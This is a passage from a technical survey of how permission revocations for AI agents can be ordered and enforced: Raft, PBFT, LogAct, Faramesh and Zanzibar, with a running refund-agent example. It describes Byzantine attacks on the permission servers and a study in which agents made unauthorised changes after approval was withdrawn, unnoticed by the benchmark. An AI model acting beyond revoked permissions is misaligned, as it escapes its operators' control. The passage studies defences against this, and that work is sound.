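*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) uses Raft in a system for AI agents that work on shared text. Each agent writes its own part and reads the others'. In Khan's example, one agent switches a project's database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are still writing for PostgreSQL. When those two try to save their work, S-Bus detects that the database description has changed since they read it and rejects the save, so they have to reread the description.

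The distributed version runs on three servers and tolerates the loss of one. The leader sends a heartbeat every 250 milliseconds, and election timeouts range from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. In one test, electing a new leader took 1,952 milliseconds. In a separate series of 30 trials, Khan shut down the leader, and the median was 1,981 milliseconds. Both figures are nearly twice the longest timeout, so waiting for a single timeout can't account for the whole delay.

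If a permission log had the same delay, no revocation could commit for about two seconds after its leader failed. An agent making 5 calls a second could make about 10 calls in 1,952 milliseconds, and three replicas could make about 29. If every call were a $500 refund and the gateways relied on stored permissions, the three replicas could issue $14,500 in refunds. Many agents are much slower. Khan puts the average step in some of the experiments at about 5 seconds. An agent at that pace would make at most one call during the election.

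The election delay is about half the 4 seconds for which a deleted AWS key kept working, but the AWS figure includes all the time until the servers refuse the key. The election delays only the revocation's entry into the log, and reaching and updating the gateways takes additional time. However, the election delay occurs only when a leader fails, while the AWS delay follows an ordinary deletion.

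The 30 trials also tested whether the system's records survived the loss of a leader. In each trial, one agent read an item, and then Khan shut down the leader. A second agent changed the item through the new leader, and the first agent tried to save work based on the old version. The new leader rejected the outdated work all 30 times. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 88.6%.

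Khan also describes a gap of about 5 milliseconds between when S-Bus answers an agent's read and when it copies the record of that read to the other servers. A crash during that gap can lose the record. A permission service would have the same flaw if it confirmed a revocation before copying it. Raft's commit rule prevents this, but only if the surrounding software waits for the commit before replying.

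S-Bus orders changes to the agents' shared work, not permission grants and revocations. It also assumes that agents cooperate and don't forge their requests. A permission log can't rely on that assumption, because permissions are often revoked when an agent has stopped behaving as expected. The election times should apply to a permission log with the same software and settings, but the tests provide little evidence of how well gateways would enforce its entries.

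### Faramesh: consistent policy, protocol left open

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that decides whether to permit, defer or deny each action an agent proposes. A tool may carry out an action only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action. When several servers make these decisions, Fatmi requires the policy to be strongly consistent within each tenant (one customer's separate part of a shared system), because otherwise two servers could decide the same request differently.

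Fatmi prescribes no protocol for this. A Raft-style leader would qualify, as would other quorum-based designs. If the servers lose their leader or their quorum, they must deny or defer actions. Under that rule, the 10 calls an agent might make during a two-second election would wait or fail, and no refund would go through on an outdated permission. But every routine election also interrupts legitimate work.

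Faramesh keeps a separate ordered record of decisions for each tenant. By design, it imposes no order across tenants, so unrelated customers don't slow each other down. But if one agent worked for two tenants, an administrator would have to revoke its rights in both to stop it completely, and one revocation could take effect well before the other.

Caching is harder to reconcile with prompt revocation. Fatmi allows servers to reuse earlier decisions from caches that may lag behind, provided they check the fingerprint of the action. The fingerprint identifies what the agent wants to do, so it stays the same when an administrator revokes the right to do it. Elsewhere Fatmi adds that a cached decision is valid only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. Checking this would detect a revocation, but the server needs the current policy version to do so, which again requires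 a reliable read.

The published tests don't cover this problem. Fatmi ran them on one Apple M1 computer with a single process making the decisions and only one copy of the policy, so copies could not disagree and a quorum could not be lost. The checks themselves did well. None of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version succeeded, and in 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, the system denied or deferred the action every time.

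The tests suggest that a quorum-confirmed check would be fast enough within one data centre. Faramesh's median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. Adding an exchange of 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, the range Ongaro and Ousterhout give, would bring the total to roughly 3 to 22 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds an AI model often needs to choose its next action.

A permit in Faramesh can have an expiry time, and an administrator can revoke it before the agent uses it. The revocation must block any later use but does not undo completed actions, so it must reach the component that carries out the action. If that component checks only the signature, the action and the expiry time, it will accept a revoked permit until the permit expires, even if the ordering service committed the revocation within milliseconds.

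## PBFT, for servers that may lie

Raft is designed for servers that may crash or lose contact but never send false messages. Suppose an attacker takes over S1, the leader of the shop's five servers. S1 sends S2 and S3 an entry 42 that revokes the agent's refund right, and sends S4 and S5 an entry 42 that raises the agent's limit to $1,000. It then tells all four that entry 42 is committed. Raft's check for mismatched logs doesn't expose the difference, because it compares only entry numbers and terms, and both versions have number 42 and term 7. A gateway that queries S2 then refuses refunds, while one that queries S4 allows them.

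Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation. It is one kind of Byzantine fault, a term that covers any behaviour by a faulty machine, including deliberate lies. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented PBFT, a protocol that keeps a single log despite such faults. The servers compare what the leader sent them before they apply it.

### Why one liar requires four servers

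Let n be the number of servers and f the largest number that may be faulty. A service that has to keep working while f servers are silent can wait for only n − f replies. But the silent servers may be honest and slow, in which case f of the servers that did reply may be lying. The honest replies still have to outnumber the false ones:

(n − f) − f > f, so n > 3f

The smallest possible service therefore has 3f + 1 servers, and its quorum is n − f = 2f + 1. Any two quorums share at least

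2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

servers. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one is honest.

With f = 1, PBFT has four servers and a quorum is three. The quorums {S1, S2, S3} and {S1, S3, S4} share S1 and S3. If S1 lies, it can vote for a revocation in one quorum and a grant in the other, but S3 will vote for only one of them. Two Raft quorums may share only one server, and if that server lies, the revocation and the grant can both get a majority.

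PBFT tolerates at most f faulty servers. If the attacker controlled both S1 and S2, those two servers could form one quorum with S3 for the revocation and another with S4 for the grant.

### Three phases

In PBFT, the administrator's console signs each request, so a lying leader can't invent a grant or alter a revocation. It can still misuse two genuine requests. Suppose the administrator asks to revoke the refund right just as a colleague asks to raise its limit to $1,000. Each request should pass through three phases:

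1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a number and sends it to the other servers with a digest, a short fingerprint of the request. The message also names the current view, a period under one leader, like a Raft term. A server refuses the message if it has already accepted a different request under that number in that view.
2. **Prepare.** Every server except the leader sends the digest it accepted to all the others. A server has prepared the entry once it holds the leader's message and 2f matching prepare messages, which may include its own.
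3. **Commit.** A server that has prepared the entry sends everyone a commit message. Once it holds 2f + 1 matching commit messages, including its own, it applies the entry after all lower-numbered ones.

Now S1 sends the revocation to S2 and the grant to S3 and S4, both as entry 42. S2 needs two matching prepare messages for the revocation and has only its own, so it cannot prepare it. S3 and S4 each have two for the grant, so both prepare it. If S1 then sends a commit message to S3 alone, S3 has three commit messages and applies the grant, while S4 has two and waits. No honest server can apply the revocation as entry 42.

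The commit phase protects this result when the leader changes. Once S3 completes the prepare phase, no honest server can have prepared a different entry 42 in the same view. But S3 cannot yet confirm that enough other servers have prepared the grant to carry it into the next view. Three commit messages confirm that at least two honest servers have prepared it.

### Replacing a lying leader

A console that gets no timely reply sends its request to all the servers, so S1 can't hide the revocation. Each server starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the server has executed the request, it stops taking part in the old view and sends a view-change message. The message contains the evidence for every entry the server has prepared since its last agreed checkpoint.

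Leadership rotates in a fixed order, and S2 is next. S2 needs view-change messages from three servers, counting its own. Any three include S3 or S4, and both have evidence for the grant, so S2 must propose the grant as entry 42 again. It forwards the view-change messages with its proposal, so the other servers can repeat the calculation and reject a leader that leaves something out. The revocation becomes entry 43, and every honest server ends with the refund right revoked.

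S1's lie delayed the revocation but did not split the log. Because the leader role rotates, at most f faulty leaders can serve in a row, but the timeout doubles after each failed view.

A lying leader can still choose an order that suits it. S1 could have followed the protocol, numbered the revocation 42 and the grant 43, and left the agent with a $1,000 limit. PBFT guarantees that the honest servers share one order, but not that the leader chose it fairly. The administrator should therefore check the agent's rights after the revocation commits and again after any pending grants commit.

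### What a client must collect

Any one server may lie, so a client can't rely on a single reply. After an ordinary request, the console waits for matching replies from f + 1 servers, which is two of the four. At most one server lies, so at least one of the two replies is honest.

A permission check changes nothing, so PBFT allows a faster method. The gateway asks all four servers and waits for three matching replies (2f + 1). Two would not be enough, because S1 could lie and an honest server that had fallen behind could give the same outdated answer. Once a revocation has committed, at least two honest servers have prepared it and include it in their answers, so at most two answers can be outdated. If the gateway can't get three matching replies, it resends the check as an ordinary request.

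The console may not be able to forward the replies to a gateway as proof, because PBFT authenticates most messages with codes based on a secret shared by two machines. On 1999 hardware, computing such a code took about 10 microseconds, compared with 43 milliseconds for a digital signature. But only the other machine that shares the secret can verify the code. If the shop wants proof of a revocation that other machines can verify, the servers have to sign their replies digitally.

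### The cost in messages

To commit a change, a Raft leader sends one message to each follower and each follower answers, for a total of 2(n − 1) messages. In PBFT, the leader sends n − 1 messages, the other servers send (n − 1)² prepare messages, and all the servers send n(n − 1) commit messages, for a total of 2n(n − 1).

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduced this by having servers send their votes only to the leader, which combines a quorum's votes into one certificate that every server can check. HotStuff needs three rounds of voting instead of two, but the extra round lets a new leader continue from the most recent certificate it has received. A new PBFT leader has to collect and forward evidence from a quorum, so the number of signatures or codes sent in a leader change grows as n³, compared with n in HotStuff.

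The table gives the messages for one change under a working leader. The HotStuff figures cover the three rounds of voting, but not the messages that start a view or announce the result.

| Faulty servers tolerated | Raft (crashes only) | PBFT | HotStuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 messages, 3 servers | 24 messages, 4 servers | 18 messages, 4 servers |
| 2 | 8 messages, 5 servers | 84 messages, 7 servers | 36 messages, 7 servers |
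| 33 | 132 messages, 67 servers | 19,800 messages, 100 servers | 594 messages, 100 servers |

For four servers, the difference between PBFT and HotStuff is small, and permission changes are infrequent enough that 24 messages for each one is acceptable. Castro and Liskov built a file service on PBFT that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one, but their software did not yet implement leader changes, so that figure doesn't include the time needed to replace a lying leader.

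### When the cost is justified

PBFT adds little protection if one company runs all four servers and one stolen password gives access to all of them. Castro and Liskov assume that servers fail independently, and recommend a different operating system, software version, root password and administrator for each.

Separate organisations come closer to this. Suppose the shop, its payment company and two online marketplaces share one permission log. None wants another to host it, because the host could quietly drop a revocation. If each runs one server, the log survives one dishonest member. The release notes for Hyperledger Fabric 3.0, software for ledgers shared between organisations, recommend its Byzantine ordering service over Raft here, provided that fewer than a third of the parties running the servers are untrustworthy. The limit applies to parties because a shop that ran two of the four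 servers could exceed f by itself. Alsalih, in a doctoral thesis that proposes a competing protocol, objects that the number of messages in Fabric's version grows with the square of the number of servers. This growth matters much more with a hundred members than with four.

A single company may do better with monitoring. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) shows that an attacker who controls the service governing a group of agents can bypass their access controls. Its fully Byzantine-tolerant design gives the strongest protection but is much slower, while its designs based on monitoring or auditing stop most types of attack with little overhead. But an audit can't bring back the refund if it finds a false permission after the agent has used it.

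### What PBFT leaves unprotected

An attacker who steals an administrator's console can sign a grant for $50,000 refunds, and four honest servers will number it like any other request. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a faulty client can write garbage if it has write access. The servers can enforce fixed rules, such as requiring two administrators' signatures on any limit above $1,000. Once someone discovers the theft and revokes the console's rights, the revocation takes effect at the same point in every honest server's log.

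PBFT doesn't keep the log secret either, because each server needs the contents to execute requests and a dishonest one can leak them. It also can't stop a compromised tool gateway from allowing a refund after receiving three honest replies that refunds are forbidden. To prevent that, the payment service has to check the permission itself.

### Agents as voters

Some researchers have replaced the servers' fixed programs with AI agents that try to agree by exchanging messages. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers and none was malicious, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely warning the larger model that liars might be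 present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may do better. The test was also easier than S1's attack, because each agent had to send the same message to everyone, even in other runs that included malicious agents.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, improved agreement in a similar game with a few lines of conventional code that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them. In one set of ten trials per condition, with 15 honest agents and two malicious ones, agreement rose from 10% to 100%. The malicious agents pushed towards the extremes, where the filter works best, and a choice between a grant and a revocation has no extremes to discard. Still, the result suggests that ordinary software should number the permission changes.

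Agents might be more useful for judging whether a permission change is wise, which PBFT's servers can't do. Several designs aim to protect such judgements from a malicious minority. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) has some agents propose answers and others score them, without a leader, and reports better answers despite malicious agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives more weight to confident agents. A malicious agent can misreport its confidence, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has the recipients assess it instead.

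Copies of one model can all make the same mistake without any of them being malicious. Suppose each voter wrongly approves a dangerous grant 18.5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a vote that needs three approvals out of four passes the grant 2.2% of the time, and one that needs five out of seven passes it 0.3% of the time. If the voters always err together, both votes pass it 18.5% of the time. PBFT's limit of f faulty voters then gives no protection, because either none of the voters are faulty or all of them are.

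He and Yu (2026) prove in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that if enough copies to form a quorum approve the same bad change with probability p, adding more copies can't bring the risk below p. When votes are partly correlated, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred voters count as fewer than two independent ones. Voting can still work on open questions if the wrong answers differ and the right ones agree, but a vote to approve or reject has only one wrong answer, so voters who err all give the same answer.

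Using different models helps, but it is unclear how much. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), agents reviewed proposed changes to databases, cloud systems and access rights. A single agent approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, a panel built on one model 21.0%, and a panel of different models with different roles 0.3%. The first two rates differ by less than the margin of error, so extra copies of one model brought no measurable benefit. But the one-model panel used only a compact model, while the mixed panel also had larger models, vetoes and weighted votes, so diversity doesn't explain the whole improvement. He and Yu also wrote the scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves.

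Other evidence is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

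The mixed panel in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and rejected 3.1% of safe changes. That delay and error rate are acceptable for grants, but a revocation shouldn't wait for a vote, because a mistaken rejection would leave the old permission in force.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* also proves that signed votes alone can't guarantee that an approved change is valid. A guarantee requires something more, such as a trusted verifier or a fixed rule. With the two-signature rule, the PBFT servers would reject the $50,000 grant until a second administrator signed, even if a panel of agents unanimously recommended it.

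## LogAct, with permission changes and actions in one log

Raft and PBFT number every grant and revocation, but not the agent's actions. Suppose the permission log holds a $500 refund grant as entry 41 and its revocation as entry 42. At about the time entry 42 commits, replica A sends a $400 refund, and the gateway in Europe admits it under entry 41. Because the refund has no number, its order relative to the revocation can't be determined from the log.

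There may be no agreed answer. The gateway's clock puts the refund 0.03 seconds earlier, but that is within the margin of error of the shop's clocks. Neither event could have influenced the other, so they have no causal order. The gateway's records show that it relied on entry 41, but not whether entry 42 existed by then. The permission log can't settle a dispute between the shop and its payment company over who should bear the loss.

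*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta that numbers permission changes and actions in one log. An agent writes each action it intends to take into the log, and the action runs only after a later entry approves it. Changes to the approval rules are also entries, so anyone can compare the numbers of an approval and a revocation to see which came first.

### Who writes what

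The log, called the AgentBus, is linearizable. A program that adds an entry gets back the entry's number, and other programs can read a range of entries or wait for the next entry of a given type. LogAct relies on the underlying storage to copy the log between machines, which could be done with a protocol such as Raft.

Four kinds of component share the log. The Driver sends the conversation to a language model and turns the reply into an intended action, called an intention. Voters judge the intention, the Decider counts their votes, and the Executor carries out what the Decider approves.

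| Entry | Written by | Read by | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Users and other agents | Driver | A customer asks for $400 back |
| Inference output | Driver | Driver, optionally Voters | The model's reply |
| Intention | Driver | Voters | Refund $400 on order 88 |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally other Voters | Approve |
| Commit | Decider | Executor | The refund may go ahead |
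| Abort | Decider | Driver | The refund may not go ahead |
| Result | Executor | Driver | The payment service's reply |
| Policy | Administrators, and a Driver when it starts | All components | Withdraw the refund right |

In LogAct, Voters decide whether an intention that already has its number may run, whereas servers in Raft and PBFT vote on which leader to follow or which command gets which number. The required votes in LogAct also don't have to come from overlapping sets. A policy can require only the first vote to arrive, approval from either or both of two kinds of Voter, or no votes.

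A refund right would be part of a Voter's policy. One policy entry might set a rule-based Voter to approve refunds of up to $500, and a later one might set it to reject all refunds. A Voter reads the log in order, so if the revocation is entry 23, the Voter reaches it before an intention at entry 30. Unlike a gateway with an outdated copy of the permissions, a slow Voter therefore delays the agent rather than approving new refunds under the old rule. The AgentBus lets each reader select which types of entry it receives, so this works only if the Voter reads policy entries as well as intentions.

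The AgentBus also restricts which types of entry each component may write. Without that restriction, an Executor running harmful code could add its own votes or grant itself refunds. But the published interface has only one policy type, and a Driver must write a policy entry to announce itself when it starts. A shop that kept refund rights in policy entries would need a narrower rule that lets a Driver write them only to announce itself. That rule would matter in a setup like the one Balakrishnan and colleagues tested, where the Driver ran alongside the Executor.

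### Replacing a Driver that is still running

A Driver that has stopped responding may have crashed or only lost its connection temporarily. If a replacement starts and the old Driver comes back, both will propose actions in reply to the same message, and the customer may get two refunds.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prevent this with a fence in the log. Suppose Driver B starts while Driver A is still running. B first writes a policy entry that names B as the Driver. At the same moment, A writes an intention. The log accepts both, making B's policy entry number 9 and A's intention number 10. Every component that reads the intention must ignore it, because the latest policy entry before number 10 names B as the Driver.

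The components all read entry 9 before entry 10, so they reach the same verdict without using a clock or consulting one another. When A reads entry 9, it shuts down unless it has already sent an announcement of its own that might reach the log after entry 9 and put it back in charge.

Fences usually reject a request that carries an old epoch. Here the rejected intention has a higher entry number than the handover, so a reader has to remember which Driver is in charge and check who wrote the intention. If A's intention had landed before the handover, it would still count, and B would find it when reading the log.

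### A revocation that races with a refund

Suppose an administrator revokes the refund right while replica A is processing a $400 refund. The revocation can enter the log just after the Decider's commit or just before it.

| Entry | Commit lands first | Revocation lands first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Intention: refund $400 | Intention: refund $400 |
| 21 | Vote: approve | Vote: approve |
| 22 | Commit | Policy: withdraw the refund right |
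| 23 | Policy: withdraw the refund right | Commit |

If the commit lands first, the Executor sends the refund to the payment service after entry 23, so the payment happens after the revocation. Everyone reading the log can still agree that the Decider approved the refund while the agent had the right, because entry 22 precedes entry 23.

LogAct doesn't require the Executor to check the policy again before it pays. The Executor reads a commit, carries out the intention and writes the result. According to the list of entry types, every component reads policy entries, so the Executor could make a second check. But LogAct defines policies only for Drivers, Voters and the Decider, and it describes no policy check between commit and execution. Because the commit is final, the customer gets the $400.

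A revocation under this rule stops later approvals, but it doesn't stop an action that already has one. When nothing has failed, the log of a LogAct agent holds at most one unfinished intention at a time, so at most one can still take effect after the revocation. But that intention can be a whole program, and in one of the tests, a single intention processed 816 folders. If a single intention looped over 816 orders and refunded $500 on each, it would pay out $408,000, and a revocation that came just after its commit wouldn't stop any of the refunds. A shop that relies on the one-intention limit should make its Voters reject any intention that contains more than one refund.

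If the Executor checked again, it would read to the end of the log before starting, find entry 23 and refuse. This would help most when an approved action had been waiting, for example because the Executor was busy or restarting. It wouldn't close the gap completely, for the same reason that a gateway's linearizable read doesn't. The check would also be in the Executor, which is the easiest component to subvert because it is the only one that runs code written by the model.

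A revocation logged before the commit is easier to handle. This happens when the Decider reads the vote at entry 21 and sends its commit before reading the revocation at entry 22. The Executor reads the log in order, so it sees the revocation before the commit and could discard the commit without an extra query. LogAct applies this rule to replaced Drivers but not to permissions. A vote can also be logged after a revocation that the Voter hadn't read when it judged the intention. So even with a single log, the shop has to decide whether a refund counts as happening at its intention, its vote or its commit. Using the commit catches the most revocations without a further check.

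### Checking at the moment of payment

To catch a revocation that arrives after the commit, the payment service has to check the permission and make the payment in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues for this kind of check and tests it in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*.

One of the experiments used three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark for shop agents. Just before the agent made its first change to an account or order, the test withdrew approval for that change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B each attempted all three tasks. Without a permission check at the moment of the change, all 12 runs made unauthorised changes, and the benchmark gave each of them full marks. No run made unauthorised changes when the check was in place, but the design guarantees this result because the service refuses exactly what the experiment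 counts as a violation. The 12 runs without the check are more informative because they show that an agent can finish its task successfully without anything revealing that it had lost permission.

Common agent software has the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit both run an approved call without rereading the approval. In tests with LangChain, a checking layer refused 28 writes that the unmodified software carried out without permission. The check added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical admission time, compared with a simpler authorisation check.

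An indivisible check is harder when the payment service belongs to another company and can't lock the shop's log while it pays. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service instead issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and expires. The payment service can still accept a reservation after the permission behind it has been revoked. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the payment service may accept it up to τ + 2ε after issue. For a 5-second reservation and clocks accurate to 0.05 seconds, the limit is 5.1 seconds.

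### One log per agent

LogAct gives each logical agent its own log. The shop's three replicas work independently, so each would need a log. An administrator withdrawing the refund right would have to write to all three. The revocation might become entry 23 in replica A's log, entry 57 in replica B's and entry 8 in replica C's. Each log shows which of its own refunds came before the revocation, but comparing entry numbers across logs doesn't show which entry came first. Zhu and Wang avoid such comparisons by having each service order only the effects it accepted, relative to its own barrier.

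Separate logs also let replicas disagree again, because when two administrators write directly to the agents' logs, their changes may appear in a different order in each. The shop therefore still needs a permission log to number the changes, and each policy entry should include that number so that a Voter can detect a missing change.

If the three replicas shared one log, a single revocation would cover them all. However, LogAct allows only one Driver per log and is designed for one unfinished intention at a time. If a refund took six seconds from intention to result, one log could handle 10 refunds a minute, compared with 30 for three separate logs. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave the details of coordinating several agents to future work.

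*L3M* (2026), a later design, also keeps one log per agent and stores tool calls, their results and changes to grants as numbered records. Only one process, called the sequencer, writes to the log, and all other processes queue messages for it. A queued revocation has no number yet, so an administrator has to wait for the sequencer to record it before treating it as ordered.

With several logs, the administrator also needs to know when the revocation has reached the last one. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) considers the same problem for tool gateways, and counts a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a declared list has returned a receipt and independent observations of the tools' effects agree. The shop could likewise collect an entry number from each agent's log, but its list would have to include every log. LogAct can start sub-agents with their own logs, and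 a sub-agent missing from the list would keep its refund right while the administrator's console showed the revocation as complete.

The location of each log determines what happens in a partition. A replica cut off from its log can't record an intention or receive a commit, so it stops acting (fails closed). If replica C and its log are both in Asia and the administrator is on the other side of the partition, replica C keeps working under the old policy. Keeping the log with the administrators would prevent this, but replica C would then stop whenever a partition separated it from the log.

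### An Executor that stops halfway

A Raft server that restarts can rebuild its permission table by replaying the log, because the table is the server's own copy. LogAct can restore its Driver, Voters and Decider in much the same way. The Executor is different because it changes things outside the log, so replaying a refund would pay the customer twice.

Suppose the Executor crashes after reading the commit at entry 22 and before writing a result. The refund may have gone through, or the request may never have left the machine. The log is the same in both cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim for at-most-once execution, which means that the Executor never repeats an action on its own initiative, even if that leaves some actions undone. Recovery takes four steps:

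1. The restarted Executor writes a special result entry to report the restart.
2. The Driver passes this to the model, which proposes new intentions, such as reading the log and asking the payment service about order 88.
3. The Voters and the Decider judge these intentions like any others.
4. The Executor runs the approved ones, and the model then proposes to finish the refund, undo it or leave it alone.

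This changes the outcome of the earlier race. If the revocation is entry 23 and the refund never left the machine, finishing the refund requires a new intention, which the Voters reject under the new policy. Without the crash, the refund would have gone through. The revocation can also hinder recovery. If it withdrew every payment right, including the right to look up payments, the agent couldn't find out whether the customer already had the money. An emergency revocation should therefore leave the lookup right in place.

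The old Executor may also still be running. The special result entry acts as a fence within the log, but a program the old Executor has already started can keep calling outside services. Either the new Executor has to get those services to refuse calls from the old one, or the services have to tolerate repeated calls. A payment service could tolerate them by accepting each intention number from a given log only once, much as Raft uses request identifiers to avoid executing a command twice.

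Duplicate entries in the log are harmless. Two Deciders can run at once because they reach the same decision from the same votes and policy, and the Executor ignores the second commit.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a task that computed checksums (short fingerprints used to detect changes) for about 2,000 folders of code. They stopped one unusually slow run after 155 seconds, with 1,184 folders done. A recovery agent read the log, counted the finished lines in the output file, and found that the original program was listing files inefficiently. After 31 seconds of investigation and testing, it finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

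Refunds would be a harder test of recovery than checksums, which can be computed twice without harm. The recovery agent also had a file that recorded exactly how far the first agent had got. The policy approved every intention automatically, so the test didn't cover recovery under Voters or after a revocation. The designers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a model-led recovery will leave everything in order.

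Another person, program or replica may refund order 88 between the vote and the payment. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore advise against votes that depend on the current state of the outside world. A Voter can instead require the intention to include a safeguard, such as telling the payment service to refund the order only if nobody has already done so.

### What the log costs

Logging everything takes little space because the log stores only what is new in each request to the model, even though the model receives the whole conversation every time. In a 30-second task in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small C program, the log grew to about 80 KB. Of that, 70 KB was the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model at the start. If the log kept growing by the other 10 KB every 30 seconds, an agent working for 24 hours would add about 29 MB.

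Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the time spent in each stage with different kinds of storage, both with automatic approval and with one required vote. Waiting for the model took most of the time even with slower storage, including an in-house database spread over several regions. Voting took the next most time, but far less, and the Decider's share was too small to see on their chart. The result should carry over to a refund agent that spends seconds on each customer, but less well to one that handles routine refunds with fixed rules and rarely calls a model.

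The choice of storage determines which failures a revocation survives. The fastest option keeps the log in memory, so a crash erases every policy entry, including the one that withdrew the refund right. SQLite, a small database on the same machine, preserves the log through a restart but not through the permanent loss of that machine. A revocation that has to survive such a loss needs one of the remote databases.

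## Google Zanzibar and permission checks that are recent enough

A LogAct agent has to wait for its log before every action. Zanzibar, Google's shared permission system, avoids this wait for most checks by answering them from a nearby copy of the permissions, which may be several seconds old. A caller that needs newer data can specify how recent the copy must be. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system after more than five years of use by services such as Google Drive, Maps and YouTube.

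Zanzibar stores permissions as short statements, such as "Bob is a viewer of document X" or "the members of group Y are viewers of document X". A check asks whether a user has a certain relation to an object, which can require following a chain of groups within groups. For the online shop, one statement could make the agent a member of a refund group, and another could let that group's members issue refunds. R1 would delete the statement that makes the agent a member.

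### The new enemy problem

Zanzibar's designers wanted above all to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access can still see material added afterwards. Pang and colleagues give two examples:

- **Ignoring the order of two permission changes.** Alice removes Bob from a folder's permission list. She then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. If a server applies the second change without the first, Bob can read the new documents.
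- **Applying an old permission list to new content.** Alice removes Bob from a document's permission list, then asks Charlie to add text to the document. If a server checks Bob against the list from before his removal, he can read the new text.

Alice may have asked Charlie by phone, in which case no machine recorded the link between the two events. Counters could then put the events in the wrong order, as in Lamport's phone-call example. Zanzibar uses physical time instead.

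### Timestamps that respect phone calls

Zanzibar keeps its data in Spanner, Google's global database, which gives every change a timestamp. The timestamps come from TrueTime, a clock service that returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time. Google narrows the interval with GPS receivers and atomic clocks. In 2012, the uncertainty was usually about 4 milliseconds in either direction.

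Suppose the server handling R1 asks for the time and receives the interval from 10:00:02.000 to 10:00:02.008. It then does three things:

1. It takes the end of the interval, 10:00:02.008, as R1's timestamp.
2. It waits until even the earliest possible time is past 10:00:02.008, which takes about 8 milliseconds. This step is called commit wait.
3. It makes R1 visible and confirms it to the administrator.

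By the time the administrator sees the confirmation, the true time is later than R1's timestamp. If she now phones a colleague who issues G2, the server handling G2 chooses a timestamp no earlier than the true time at which the request arrives. With s for a timestamp and t for the true time of an event:

s(R1) < t(R1 confirmed) < t(G2 issued) ≤ s(G2)

So G2 gets the later timestamp, even though the two servers exchanged no message about R1. This property is called external consistency. Google Cloud's *Spanner* explains that if one transaction finishes before another starts to commit, no reader can see the second's effect without also seeing the first's. Linearizability is the special case in which each transaction is a single read or write of a single object.

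Spanner confirms a change only after the commit wait ends, so no person or program can react to the confirmation before then. This lengthens the shortest time in which one event can cause another, which in effect meets Lamport's condition on clock error. The wait protects even a monitoring program that reacts within a millisecond. Spanner also puts concurrent changes in one order, but that order doesn't show what the administrators intended.

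The guarantee fails if the true time falls outside the interval. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a version for companies that run Spanner on their own machines, without GPS receivers or atomic clocks. One server supplies the time, and the other machines widen their intervals to allow for network delay and clock drift. With some exceptions, Google doesn't support this version while an operator moves a running virtual machine to other hardware. Commit wait can overlap with the messages the servers exchange to agree on a write, so it adds no delay as long as the uncertainty is smaller than the time that exchange takes.

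### Snapshots and zookies

Spanner keeps old versions of its data, so Zanzibar can evaluate a check at a snapshot, which contains every change up to a chosen time and none after it. Together with external consistency, this prevents the error in the folder example, because a snapshot recent enough to include the new documents' link to the folder also includes Bob's earlier removal from the folder.

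The document example needs something more. A snapshot from before Bob's removal has its changes in the right order, but it is too old to protect the new text. Always using the newest data would solve this, but many checks would then have to wait for messages between regions and would fail when those messages couldn't get through. Zanzibar instead uses a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp in a form that callers can't read:

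1. When Charlie is about to save his text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar evaluates this "content-change check" at the latest snapshot. If the answer is yes, it returns a zookie with a later timestamp than any permission change made before the check.
2. The document service saves the text and the zookie together, so that neither can exist without the other.
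3. When Bob opens the document, the service sends the zookie with its check. Zanzibar can use any snapshot at least as recent as the zookie.

In the invented timeline below, Alice removes Bob at 10:00:00, and Charlie saves his text with a zookie for 10:00:04. The old text has a zookie from the previous day. The server nearest Bob has a copy of the permissions that is 8 seconds behind.

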